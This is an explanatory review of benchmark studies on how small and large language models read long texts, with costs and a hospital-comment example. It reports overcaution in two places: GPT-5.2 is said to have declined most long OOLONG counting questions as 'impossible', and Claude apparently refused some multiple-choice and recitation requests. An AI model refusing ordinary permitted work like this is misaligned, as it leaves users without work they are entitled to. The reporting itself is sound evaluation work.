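*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on more realistic material, with 1,500 tasks built from real documents of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Some tasks require the whole text, such as sorting documents into groups and giving each group's share. Training for long inputs improved scores more than adding parameters did. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, was in the bottom third of models with Qwen3-8B, while a newer Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters was in the middle third. But the models differ in age as well as size, and the five models representing the top third are all large or of undisclosed size.

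How a pipeline supplies the text can matter more than the model's tier. Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, asked two cheap OpenAI models 162 questions about three machine manuals. With all three manuals in the prompt, GPT-5.4 mini answered 75.9% correctly and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano 70.4%, a difference of nine answers. When the models instead received passages selected by a search step, they scored 67.3% and 63.6%. Nano with the full manuals therefore beat mini with search results. It also cost more, because loading the manuals cost 26 times as much per question as searching them, while nano's input price was just over a quarter of mini's.

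### Labelling short texts

Many bulk-reading jobs consist of assigning each short text to one of a few given categories. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, ran 19 language models on 18 such tasks, for example labelling a post's stance or a news article's ideology. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall in one number, and averaged it over a task's labels so that each label counted equally. Some of the median scores over the 15 main tasks, with the measured costs, were:

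| Model | Cost per 1,000 texts | Median F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $7.90 | 65.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $6.08 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.86 | 66.9 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | $0.60 | 63.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.44 | 59.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.12 | 58.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.06 | 61.1 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest median of all 19 models at about a ninth of Fable's cost. Gemma, an open model with 31 billion parameters, came within about four points of Fable at less than a hundredth of the cost. Much as in ConvoMem, a mid-priced model did as well as the best, and most of the cheapest models were some way behind. The OpenAI and Gemini models ran at low reasoning effort, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

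Luna's confidence was also a poor guide to its errors. On the median task it reported at least 90% confidence for 86% of the texts, but only about 64% of those labels were right. A person who checked only the labels that Luna marked as doubtful would miss most of its mistakes. Haiku 4.5 reported the same confidence for only 19% of texts, and about 85% of those labels were right, so low price alone doesn't explain the problem.

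These tasks contain little that is rare. Each has at most 500 texts, and a label with a share of 0.2% would appear once.

### Starting with the smallest model that works

Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, recommend that social scientists start with small, open models and validate the results. They argue that published benchmarks can't settle which model suits a given study, because test questions leak into training data, developers choose comparisons that favour their own models, and a general score may not measure the researcher's task. Researchers therefore have to label a sample of their own documents by hand and test the model on it, whichever model they choose. Once they have this test, they have little reason to use a model larger than the smallest one that passes. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar don't claim that small models read as well as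 large ones.

Small open models also make studies easier to repeat. Researchers can save and share the exact version they used, whereas a company may change or withdraw a commercial model. Stoltz and colleagues estimate that an ordinary consumer graphics card can run a model of 16 to 24 billion parameters if its parameters are stored at reduced precision. Smaller models also use less energy.

Validation is the weak point of this advice when the content of interest is rare. Suppose the hospital labels 500 randomly chosen comments by hand. If a complaint appears in 0.2% of comments, the sample would contain one example on average, and there is a 37% chance (0.998⁵⁰⁰) that it would contain none. A model could then get a perfect score without being tested on that complaint. To expect ten examples, staff would have to read 5,000 comments, half the collection. Adding invented complaints to the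 sample would avoid this problem, but only for complaints that someone has thought of.

### What a reading costs

OpenAI cut Luna's price by about 80% in July 2026, by which time customers had become much more interested in price, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Claude Haiku 5.5 followed in October at a tenth of its predecessor's price. For prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, Anthropic charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. For longer prompts, it charges $0.50 for input and $2.50 for output.

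Reading a collection of 10,000 documents of 2,000 tokens each (20 million tokens) once with Haiku costs $2 in short prompts, at $0.10 per million tokens, and $10 in long prompts, at $0.50 per million. The collection is about 20 times the size of Haiku's context window, so the user has to split it anyway, and short pieces, which suited Flash Lite better in ConvoMem, are five times cheaper. The surcharge for long prompts depends on the maker. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, notes that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Luna has the same base price but rises only to $0.20, and only above 272,000 tokens. At that rate, reading the collection in long prompts would cost $4.

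The $2 covers only input. Users can't switch off Haiku 5.5's reasoning, as Willison points out, and reasoning counts as output. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and notes on each document, that adds ten million output tokens, or $5, for a total of $7. Anthropic's 50% discount for batch processing would cut this to $3.50. Willison also counted about 1.25 times as many tokens with the newer tokenizer, so a collection that measured 20 million tokens on Haiku 4.5 would cost $2.50 to read instead of $2.

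At these prices a user can afford to read everything several times. Reading the same 20 million tokens once with OpenAI's mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra would cost $40 at its July price of $2 per million. That would pay for 20 readings with Haiku, counting input only. If each reading finds a given complaint with probability r, and the readings miss complaints independently, k readings find it with probability 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ. With r = 0.5, three readings find 87.5% of the complaints and five find 97%.

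Assuming that the readings miss things independently is optimistic, because a model that skips the last line of a long comment about parking may well skip it every time. Pooling the readings also adds false alarms. In the hospital's collection, a model that wrongly flags 1% of harmless comments would flag about 100 in one reading and, if these errors were independent too, about 490 in five. Staff would then have to find 20 real complaints among roughly 500 flagged comments, which is still far less work than reading all 10,000.

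### Themes that nobody asked about

Unlike the hospital manager's request, most of these tests specify what to find, such as Joey's instrument, the value of a key or one label from a list. The experiments on distilled models do too.

Searching a long text can become much harder when the prompt departs even slightly from the exact wording. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), which adapts existing open models to very long inputs, compares finding an exact word with finding something the prompt only describes. When the target was about 1,000 tokens back, every model identified it from the description at least 90% of the time. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models got worse with distance, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed above 75% up to 20,000 tokens. At long range, all the models, including the largest, failed on descriptions but could still find the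 exact word. When two of the models first wrote down the name of the thing described, their success rate rose from about one in seven to about seven in ten.

ConvoMem's implicit connections come closest to testing for a theme nobody asked about, because the question about the weekend doesn't mention the ankle injury. Flash and Pro scored nearly the same on these questions, and both failed about a third of them. Paying for Pro therefore gains little, but that doesn't make Flash good enough. The question about the weekend also gives the model a reason to think of the injury, whereas a request for a general report wouldn't prompt it to think of old addresses.

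Low prices partly solve this problem, because users can afford to ask directly about themes they would otherwise leave to the model. The hospital's comments come to about a million tokens on Haiku 5.5, so reading them once in short prompts costs about ten cents. For $5 of input, the hospital could ask 50 questions of the whole collection, one for each known risk, such as privacy breaches, wrong doses or lost samples. For problems nobody thought to list, it would still depend on what the model reported unprompted.

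## Does the gap between small and large models grow with length?

In the ConvoMem tests, Google's cheapest model did badly with 300 conversations in one prompt and much better when it read them in blocks of ten. If long inputs generally hurt small models more than large ones, the gap between them should grow with length. Suppose a large model answers 95% of questions correctly on a short text and 85% on a long one, while a small model falls from 90% to 60%. The gap grows from 5 points to 25. But if a small model already gets most questions wrong on a short text, its score can't fall much further. If the large model's score falls with length, the gap shrinks even though the small model hasn't improved. We can't tell these cases apart from scores at a single length.

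### Lost in the middle

The best-known early experiments on long inputs test whether accuracy depends on where in the prompt the answer is. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with its answer in a known Wikipedia paragraph. The model was given 10, 20 or 30 short passages, only one of which contained the answer. The rest were decoys, the passages a search system ranked as most relevant among those without the answer. Liu and colleagues moved the passage with the answer to different positions and measured accuracy at each one.

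They tested two open models, MPT-30B-Instruct and LongChat-13B, and two commercial ones, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3. With 20 passages, accuracy was as follows:

| Position of the answer | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 1.3 | MPT-30B | LongChat-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% | 53.7% | 68.6% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% | 51.8% | 57.4% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% | 52.2% | 55.3% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% | 52.7% | 52.5% |
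| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% | 56.3% | 55.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored higher when the answer was near the beginning or end of the input than when it was in the middle. With the answer in the tenth passage, it did worse than when it answered from memory with no passages (56.1%). Scores for Claude and MPT dipped much less in the middle, by four to five points, and LongChat's scores barely rose again when the answer was near the end.

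GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude also came in versions with larger context windows. Each model's two versions scored almost the same on prompts that fitted both, so the larger window didn't improve reading. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo 50 search results instead of 20, its accuracy rose by only about 1.5 points, although the longer list contained the answer more often.

These inputs were tiny by current standards. Twenty passages come to about 3,000 tokens, the length of some 40 of the hospital's comments.

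The experiments include one comparison of size within a family, using Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The two larger models showed the U shape, but the smallest favoured only the end of the prompt and made poorer use of the start. The U shape is therefore not limited to small models. Further training cut the difference between the 13-billion-parameter model's best and worst positions from about 20 points to 10, but barely changed the pattern in the 70-billion-parameter model.

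In a key-lookup test like the one Yoshimura and colleagues used, with up to 300 random keys, Claude was nearly perfect, while GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% in its worst case. Stating the key before the list as well as after it brought every model close to 100%. These models process text from left to right, so a question placed only at the end can't affect how they process the text before it. But the same change barely helped with the Wikipedia questions.

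Later work found that models don't always do worst in the middle of a text. *HELMET* (2024), a set of long-text tests, extends the experiment to 128,000 tokens, with the target at six evenly spaced depths. Models generally did best on the most recent text, and on long inputs they often did better in the middle than at the start. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) presents a method for reducing losses in the middle by training on questions whose answers depend on a segment of about 128 tokens somewhere in a text of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. A seven-billion-parameter model trained this way lost much less in the middle, so at least part of the weakness came from training rather than small size. McKinnon's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the position of a fact made no difference, supports the same conclusion.

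### How MRCR and GraphWalks work

Tests that hide one odd fact in a long text have become too easy for many models. MRCR (Multi-Round Co-reference Resolution) is harder because it surrounds the target with similar items. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes a test in which the model reads a long invented conversation and must retrieve one particular instance of a repeated request. In the harder version listed in LLM Stats' *MRCR v2 (8-needle)*, the conversation contains eight such items.

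For example, a user might ask eight times for a poem about waiting rooms, with hundreds of other requests in between. At the end, the model has to reproduce the third poem. It must keep track of the poems' order, because searching for "waiting rooms" turns up all eight. If it overlooks the second poem, it will mistake the fourth for the third.

GraphWalks fills the prompt with a list of one-way links between nodes and asks the model to follow them. In a breadth-first search (BFS), the model starts from one node, goes to every node one link away, then to every node two links away, and so on. Suppose the links A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E are scattered among thousands of others, and the model has to name the nodes exactly two links from A. The answer is D and E. A model that misses C→E will return only D, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 · precision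 · recall / (precision + recall), or about 67% here.

No link in GraphWalks looks important on its own. The model can't identify C→E as relevant until it has seen A→C, which may come much later in the prompt. Connecting 20 scattered complaints about old addresses is similar in that respect, although patients describe the same problem in different words, while GraphWalks links always use the same names.

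### The GPT-5.6 scores

OpenAI published scores on both tests for its three GPT-5.6 models when it released them in July 2026. At launch, a million input tokens cost $5 with Sol, $2.50 with Terra and $1 with Luna. All three accept about 1.05 million tokens, according to LayerLens' *GPT-5.6 Benchmark Review*.

| Test and length in tokens | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 | Sol's lead over Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
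| MRCR, 256K–512K | 91.5% | 89.6% | 41.3% | 81.5% | 50.2 |
| MRCR, 512K–1M | 73.8% | 72.5% | 41.3% | 74.0% | 32.5 |
| GraphWalks BFS, 256K | 90.7% | 76.9% | 81.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 |
| GraphWalks BFS, 1M | 77.1% | 71.2% | 51.2% | 45.4% | 25.9 |

The gap between Sol and Luna narrows with length on MRCR and widens on GraphWalks. On MRCR, Sol lost almost 18 points while Luna's score stayed the same. On GraphWalks, Luna lost 30 points and Sol lost fewer than 14.

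Luna's steady score on MRCR doesn't show that it copes well with length, because it had probably lost most of its accuracy before 256,000 tokens. The table has no results for shorter inputs, so we can't see where the decline began. Luna's two scores are also identical to one decimal place, which is a little odd and could be a coincidence or an error in the table.

On GraphWalks, the gap between Luna and Sol grew from 9.4 points at the shorter length to 25.9 at the longer one, but it hardly grew in proportion. Luna fell short of 100% by 18.7 points at the shorter length and 48.8 at the longer one, about twice Sol's shortfalls of 9.3 and 22.9. The gap in points matters more for someone who loses something with each missed item, as the hospital does.

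Terra's results don't follow a simple pattern by size. If tier alone determined how well the models read long texts, the order would be Sol, Terra, Luna in every row. On MRCR, Terra came within two points of Sol at both lengths, for half the price. On GraphWalks at 256,000 tokens, it was almost 14 points behind Sol and more than four behind the cheaper Luna. At a million tokens, it led Luna again, by 20 points, because its score had fallen by less than six points, the smallest decline of the three.

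GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored about 40 points higher than Luna on the shorter MRCR inputs and matched Sol on the longest ones, but it scored lower than Luna on GraphWalks at both lengths. Luna's weakness may therefore lie more in telling similar items apart, or in reproducing them exactly, than in handling long text in general.

LayerLens concludes from the MRCR scores that Luna accepts long inputs without using them and that Terra is the cheapest model suitable for large documents. Luna's 81.3% on GraphWalks contradicts the first claim, since a model has to use a 256,000-token input to follow links through it. The advice to choose Terra is more defensible for inputs close to a million tokens, where Terra scored much higher on both tests.

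Expensive models' scores also fall over this range. In the same table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9% to 68.1% on GraphWalks, and Claude Mythos 5, which had the highest scores, fell from 91.1% to 79.4%.

As with Google's price tiers, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size or distillation. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI trained all three GPT-5.6 models to reason at length before answering, so a complete lack of such training can't explain Luna's results. Terra nearly tied with Sol on MRCR, so cheaper tiers probably don't always read long text badly.

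### Nearly perfect retrieval at the top

In September 2026, the best models moved further ahead on MRCR. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at 512,000 to a million (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). That is a drop of less than four points, compared with almost 18 for GPT-5.6 Sol over the same range. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, suggests that OpenAI may have overcome a persistent problem with long inputs.

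That may be true of finding the right item among similar ones. But Astra's launch table has no GraphWalks score, so it doesn't show whether the model is as good at combining many scattered items as it is at retrieving one. The scores are also each model's best across all levels of reasoning effort, and a user who pays for each reasoning token may not want to use that much.

OpenAI still describes a loss of detail in long coding sessions. When the context window fills up, earlier models compress the work so far into a summary, and each compression can omit details such as why a fix failed. Astra can instead keep notes and search its earlier text, including anything it left out of the notes. Even a model with almost perfect retrieval inside the window needs some way to preserve what no longer fits.

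Astra scores 58.7 points above GPT-5.6 Luna at the shorter MRCR lengths and 55 points above it at the longer ones. These figures shouldn't count as the current gap between large and small models, because they compare two generations. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 41.3%, with GPT-6 Luna, released on 22 September, less than three weeks after Astra. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs* (Franzen, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna does better on benchmarks than its predecessor but remains less capable than Astra. Astra's base price of $10 per million input tokens is 100 times GPT-6 Luna's, so a buyer would pay a great deal for retrieval that a cheap model may not need if it reads the text in pieces.

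### Reciting the evidence and still getting it wrong

MRCR mainly tests whether a model can find the right text, but a model may also find it and then fail to use it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) separated these failures by taking short problems and adding irrelevant text between the information and the question.

One of Du and colleagues' tasks lists the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three. The others are school mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions on many subjects and short programming tasks. They put the information at the very start, where earlier work suggested that models would find it most easily, and filled the space between it and the question with essays. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the information and the question, and counted a recitation as correct only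 if every token was right.

The experiment used two small open models, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters and Mistral with seven billion. When multiple-choice questions were stretched to 30,000 tokens, Llama still recited 970 of 1,000 problems perfectly, as many as it did without the extra text, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24%. On the sums, most of the decline came within the first 7,000 tokens. Both models' accuracy dropped below 40%, from 96% for Llama and 68% for Mistral, while their recitation scores fell by only 8% and 2%.

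The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell on every task, by up to 48%. When they moved the information next to the question, with the blanks before both, accuracy still fell by as much as 20%. Finally, they kept tokens in the essays' positions but blocked the models from attending to them. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama's accuracy on the sums fell from 97% to 47%, even though only the distance between the information and the question differed from the short version.

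A model reading patients' comments may therefore quote a complaint correctly but still use it incorrectly. For example, it might quote all 20 complaints about old addresses but miscount them or fail to connect them with a change in the booking system.

Du and colleagues also used blank spaces to test three larger commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. These mostly lost less accuracy than the smaller models. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o and Gemini still got every sum right, while Llama's accuracy fell by 48%. On the programming tasks, GPT-4o lost about 3 points and Gemini about 2, while Llama fell by 19%. The gap between small and large models clearly grew on these two tasks.

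The gap didn't grow everywhere. On school mathematics, Llama and GPT-4o both lost about 7%, and Gemini improved. Claude lost almost 68 points on the multiple-choice questions, which left it at about 15%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so much of that drop probably came from refusals or unusable answers rather than poor reasoning. Claude's results for sums and programming are also identical at every length, which suggests a copying error in the table. Du and colleagues couldn't check recitation in the commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite long inputs, so for those models the experiment doesn't separate failures to find information from failures to use it.

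The researchers' remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant information, then start a fresh prompt with only that information and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays added to the original prompt, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored without the essays. On a different test, answering questions from a set of documents, GPT-4o gained at most four points from the same method. Mistral's larger gain is consistent with length hurting small models more, but the tests are too different for a firm comparison. The method also works only when the model can identify which passage to copy, such as when someone asks about a specific complaint.

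### Finding one fact and listing them all

Reporting on everything in a collection takes more than finding a single passage. Hamonangan (2026), in *SRRM*, compares answering questions about single facts with listing all of them. He gave three open Qwen2.5 models between 10 and 100 invented facts about people, such as someone's hair colour or Wi-Fi password. The models first answered a question about each fact and then had to reproduce the whole set. Only exact matches counted.

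| Model | Single questions, 10 facts | Single questions, 100 facts | Whole set, 10 facts | Whole set, 100 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 90% | 40% | 80% | 4% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 100% | 75% | 70% | 29% |
| 3 billion parameters | 80% | 65% | 60% | 2% |

With 100 facts, the largest model answered 65 of 100 questions correctly but listed only two facts when asked to list them all. This is the same kind of failure as a dropped theme, and it occurred even though the software limited the whole context to 4,096 tokens, about half the length of a chunk of 100 patients' comments.

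Length affected the gaps between the models differently in the two tasks. On single questions, the smallest model's score dropped by 50 points as the number of facts rose from 10 to 100, the middle one's by 25 and the largest one's by 15. The largest model scored below the smallest with 10 facts but 25 points above it with 100, as one would expect if larger models handle length better. When the models had to list everything, the largest model's score dropped more than the middle one's and ended below the smallest one's.

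Hamonangan takes the middle model's consistent lead as a sign of a real difference between the models rather than a quirk of the test. The experiment is too small to establish this, since it used one fixed set of facts, and in the runs with 10 facts a single answer was worth 10 points. He also describes the final request inconsistently, in some places as asking for a structured list of every fact and in others for a comprehensive summary. A model that interpreted it as asking for a summary would write a few sentences and score close to zero, however well it had read the text. With 100 facts, part of the text may also have been cut off, because the facts, the request and the answer all had to fit within the context limit.

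The evidence that retrieval held up better than reconstruction is stronger, because the difference appeared in all three models at every length. But the largest model has only three billion parameters, so the study can't show whether a large commercial model would also omit most of what it can retrieve.

### Where the gap opens and closes

The conflicting results would make sense if the gap first widens with length and later narrows. Small and large models may both do well on short texts. As the text grows, the small model's score falls first, which widens the gap. Once that score is near its minimum, the large model's score still has room to drop, and the gap narrows. Between 256,000 and a million tokens, the gap between Sol and Luna would then be widening on GraphWalks and narrowing on MRCR. This hypothesis would be easy to test, because it predicts that GPT-5.6 Luna would score far above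 41.3% on MRCR at 16,000 tokens.

The length at which a model starts to decline depends at least as much on the task as on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash found invented snippets of dialogue in hundreds of thousands of words, while Llama failed to add three numbers after a few thousand tokens of essays. Large models usually start to decline later, and Astra shows that training can almost eliminate the decline in retrieval up to a million tokens. On a long text, a small model may match a large one at finding a single distinctive fact but do much worse at telling similar items apart or combining scattered ones.

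If a hospital gave a small model all 800,000 tokens of comments in one prompt, the prompt would be close to the length at which Luna did worst. The same would apply to a small model monitoring a very long transcript of another AI system's work. Shorter prompts should bring the small model closer to the large one, but even a chunk of 100 comments is about 8,000 tokens, and the two small open models fell below 40% on simple sums with prompts shorter than that. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones of the same size may stay accurate on longer prompts.

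Only SRRM requires a model to report everything in the text without naming a target, but each fact occurs once and counts equally, so the model never has to distinguish common facts from rare ones. OOLONG, a benchmark that requires counts and comparisons across a whole collection, comes closer to that task.

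## Can models tell what is rare in a collection?

Someone who asks what is rare in a collection can't describe it in advance, as they could if they were searching for a known item. In a collection of patient comments, for example, no single comment shows how many other patients wrote the same thing. Suppose one patient complains about parking and about test results going to an old address. To report that only the second complaint is unusual, a model has to extract both complaints, count the comments that contain each one, and compare the counts. If it treats "sent to my old flat" and "posted to the wrong address" as different complaints, the address complaint will look rarer than it is. If it miscounts, it may report parking as a rare concern.

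### Rare features in up to 40 documents

In *The Rarity Blind Spot*, Maekawa, Iso and Bhutani (2025) introduced DiFBench, a benchmark that tests all three steps at once. They gave ten models sets of 10, 20 or 40 documents, either resumes or news summaries, and asked for the rare features of each document. A feature is a short statement, such as a skill or an award. It counts as rare if the share of documents it appears in is no higher than a threshold, which the researchers set at 2.5%, 5%, 10% or 20%.

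OpenAI's o3 wrote the features, starting from real job advertisements and news articles. A program then assembled the documents, so the researchers knew how often each feature appeared. For 40 documents and a threshold of 20%, the program chose 20 rare features, each with a target of one to eight documents, and gave all other features a target of nine or more. The prompt stated the threshold, told the model to count, and asked for the exact wording of each feature, because only exact matches scored.

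These are the F1 scores, averaged over the three set sizes and the thresholds of 10% and 20%:

| Model | Reasoning | Resumes | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 84.78 | 77.76 |
| o3 | On | 68.95 | 69.81 |
| o4-mini | On | 61.92 | 58.45 |
| Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | On | 46.41 | 36.32 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | None | 25.89 | 25.34 |
| Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | Off | 24.08 | 18.72 |
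| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 20.38 | 22.29 |
| GPT-4o | None | 12.55 | 17.12 |
| Llama 4 Scout | None | 11.87 | 7.21 |
| GPT-4o mini | None | 8.45 | 7.77 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 64 points lower on resumes with reasoning switched off. By comparison, o3 scored seven points higher than o4-mini, and GPT-4o scored four points higher than GPT-4o mini. The small reasoning model o4-mini scored almost five times as high as the larger GPT-4o. Flash, which Google trains using distillation, was the best of the ten models, so distillation doesn't prevent a model from doing well at this task.

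The four-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini is weak evidence that size doesn't matter, because both models scored near the bottom of the scale. A resume in the benchmark has room for about 24 features. If every resume were full, a program that reported every feature as rare would average an F1 of roughly 9, so GPT-4o mini may have done no better. Of the two Llama models, which also answered without reasoning, the one with 400 billion parameters scored 14 points higher on resumes than the one with 109 billion.

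Scores fell as the sets grew. At the 20% threshold, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 85% with ten documents, but most models scored below 60% with 40. Scores also fell as the threshold rose, so the rarest features were the easiest to identify. A model can recognise a unique feature by finding no second copy, but at a 20% threshold with 40 documents it has to distinguish eight appearances from nine.

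The models' main failure was reporting common features as rare. Maekawa and colleagues found that in the hardest setting, with 40 documents and a threshold of 20%, 75.9% of the features Gemini 2.5 Flash reported were common and only 22.2% were correct. (The paper's text describes the 75.9% as a share of the errors, but its table gives it as a share of everything reported. Common features made up almost 98% of the errors.) Almost every reported feature did appear somewhere in the documents. A hospital manager using such a list to find rare complaints would get about three routine complaints for every rare one.

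To reduce these errors, the researchers added a verification prompt in which Gemini compared each feature it had reported with all the documents and judged whether the feature was really rare. They discarded the features that failed, which raised F1 by 65% in relative terms. Precision rose to around 70% and recall fell slightly.

Verification can't recover a rare feature that the model left off its first list, and the model must reread the whole collection for every feature it checks. Maekawa and colleagues tried it only with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hardest setting, so the result doesn't show whether a smaller model could check its own list. DiFBench also repeats each feature word for word, so an ordinary text search could count them perfectly. But patients describe the same problem in different words, and the hospital's complaint appears in 0.2% of comments, far below the benchmark's lowest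 threshold.

### Counting across thousands of items

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested counting on much larger collections. The synthetic part of the benchmark joins many short texts, such as text messages, headlines and app reviews, into a single prompt and gives each one a date and a user number. Spam detection, for instance, involves about 140 messages at 8,000 tokens and about 2,200 at 128,000. The messages aren't labelled, so the model has to identify the spam and then answer questions about totals, particular users or changes over time. A wrong number earns partial credit of 0.75ᵈ, where d is the size of the error, so an answer off by one scores 0.75 and one off by ten scores 0.06.

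| Length in tokens | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5's lead over nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 85.56 | 85.13 | 70.96 | 14.6 |
| 16K | 84.45 | 77.65 | 54.53 | 29.9 |
| 32K | 76.12 | 64.64 | 47.81 | 28.3 |
| 64K | 61.24 | 50.14 | 41.02 | 20.2 |
| 128K | 46.36 | 40.85 | 39.31 | 7.1 |

GPT-5's lead over nano doubled between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, then shrank to half its original size by 128,000. Its lead over mini grew from less than half a point to 11 points, then fell to under six. All three models were doing badly by 128,000 tokens. The changes in GPT-5's lead support the hypothesis that the gap between small and large models first widens with length and then narrows.

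The small models mostly had trouble keeping count. When Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct label beside every text, four models gained between 0.8 and 10.9 points, and nano gained no more than GPT-5. Nano therefore understood the individual messages more or less well enough. However, the researchers had deliberately made the texts easy to label by removing any that two weaker models both got wrong. In *LCM*, a paper on managing long inputs for AI agents, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) also separate labelling from counting. Their system has a model process each item separately, and they find that ordinary code generally adds up the results better than another model would.

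The second part of OOLONG uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which the cast play Dungeons & Dragons. Fans had recorded the show's dice rolls and spells by hand, which gave the researchers reference answers to questions such as how many rolls an episode contains. The players may discuss one spell for many turns or revise an event later, so a program can't easily cut the transcript into separate items. GPT-5 kept a clear lead over the cheaper models on inputs of one to three episodes (55,000 to 175,000 tokens), averaging 47.00 against 34.55 for mini and 31.05 for nano.

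### Newer models

OpenAI and Google have since replaced these models, and later ones do better, though their scores still fall as collections grow. Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.42 on the synthetic part at 128,000 tokens, 16 points above GPT-5. The newer GPT-5.2 scored only 23.10, despite doing very well on MRCR. At 256,000 tokens it attempted 32% of the questions, compared with 83% for GPT-5, and often responded that the task was impossible. It therefore lost many points by refusing to count.

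*Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) compared GPT-5.4 with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, on 30 OOLONG questions at each input length and on RULER, an older benchmark made up largely of needle searches. At 40,000 tokens, the two models were within two points of each other on RULER (95.4% and 93.8%), but GPT-5.4 led by 21 points on OOLONG (60.0% and 38.8%). At 320,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 still scored 95.4% on RULER but fell to 47.9% on OOLONG. The comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because GPT-5.4 used medium reasoning effort while Qwen ran with its thinking mode off, which Sandlund had found worked better for Qwen.

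In *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol answered 64% of 50 OOLONG questions correctly at 128,000 tokens. Its score rose to 86% when a coding agent let it search the text and process it with scripts.

Pham and colleagues also designed a task that is closer to the hospital's problem. Of its 700 memos, 15 (2.1%) make a claim that conflicts with the rest, and each conflict shows only when memos are read together. For example, one memo names the teacher of an algebra course, another gives that teacher a class on Monday morning, and a third puts the course's teacher on Friday afternoon. Reading the memos directly, Sol identified the exact set of 15 in 44% of cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and two other open models never did, although all of them reasoned before answering. A model that found 14 of the 15 would get no credit. With a coding agent, Sol reached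 100%, Gemini 64% and Qwen 14%.

In another test, cheap models came much closer to expensive ones. *CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked models for statistics across long documents, such as how many companies raised more cash from financing than from operations. On collections averaging 92,500 tokens, GPT-5 scored 82.0% and GPT-5 mini 79.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 77.8%. On collections averaging 905,000 tokens, Pro fell to 50.7% and Flash to 37.3%.

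The shorter CorpusQA collections may have been so much easier than OOLONG at a similar length because they contain fewer items. Every CorpusQA document has at least 10,240 tokens, so the shorter collections average at most about nine documents each. A synthetic OOLONG prompt of that length can hold more than a thousand texts. The hospital's comments are also short and numerous, so OOLONG is the better guide to how well a cheap model would handle them.

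### How reasoning helps a model count

Reasoning improves counting because it lets the model make a list. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) hid between one and 20 records, each giving a city's audit score, in essays of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models how many there were. It tested 12 models with reasoning on and off, using a closely matched pair where a single model didn't offer both modes. Reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points. Without it, median accuracy in the shortest essays was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for 20.

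When a model answers immediately, it attends to all the records at once, and its internal signals for neighbouring numbers overlap. If it reasons first, it finds the records one by one, lists them, and answers from its list. Shan and colleagues showed this in Qwen3-8B by erasing parts of its internal state just before the final answer. Erasing the records in the essay left accuracy at 97%, while erasing the model's list cut it to 1%.

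Listing still fails when there are too many items. If a model misses each record independently with probability γ, it counts N records correctly with probability (1 − γ)ᴺ. If γ is 1%, it would count 20 records correctly 82% of the time but 200 records only 13% of the time. The chance of a miss also rises with the length of the text.

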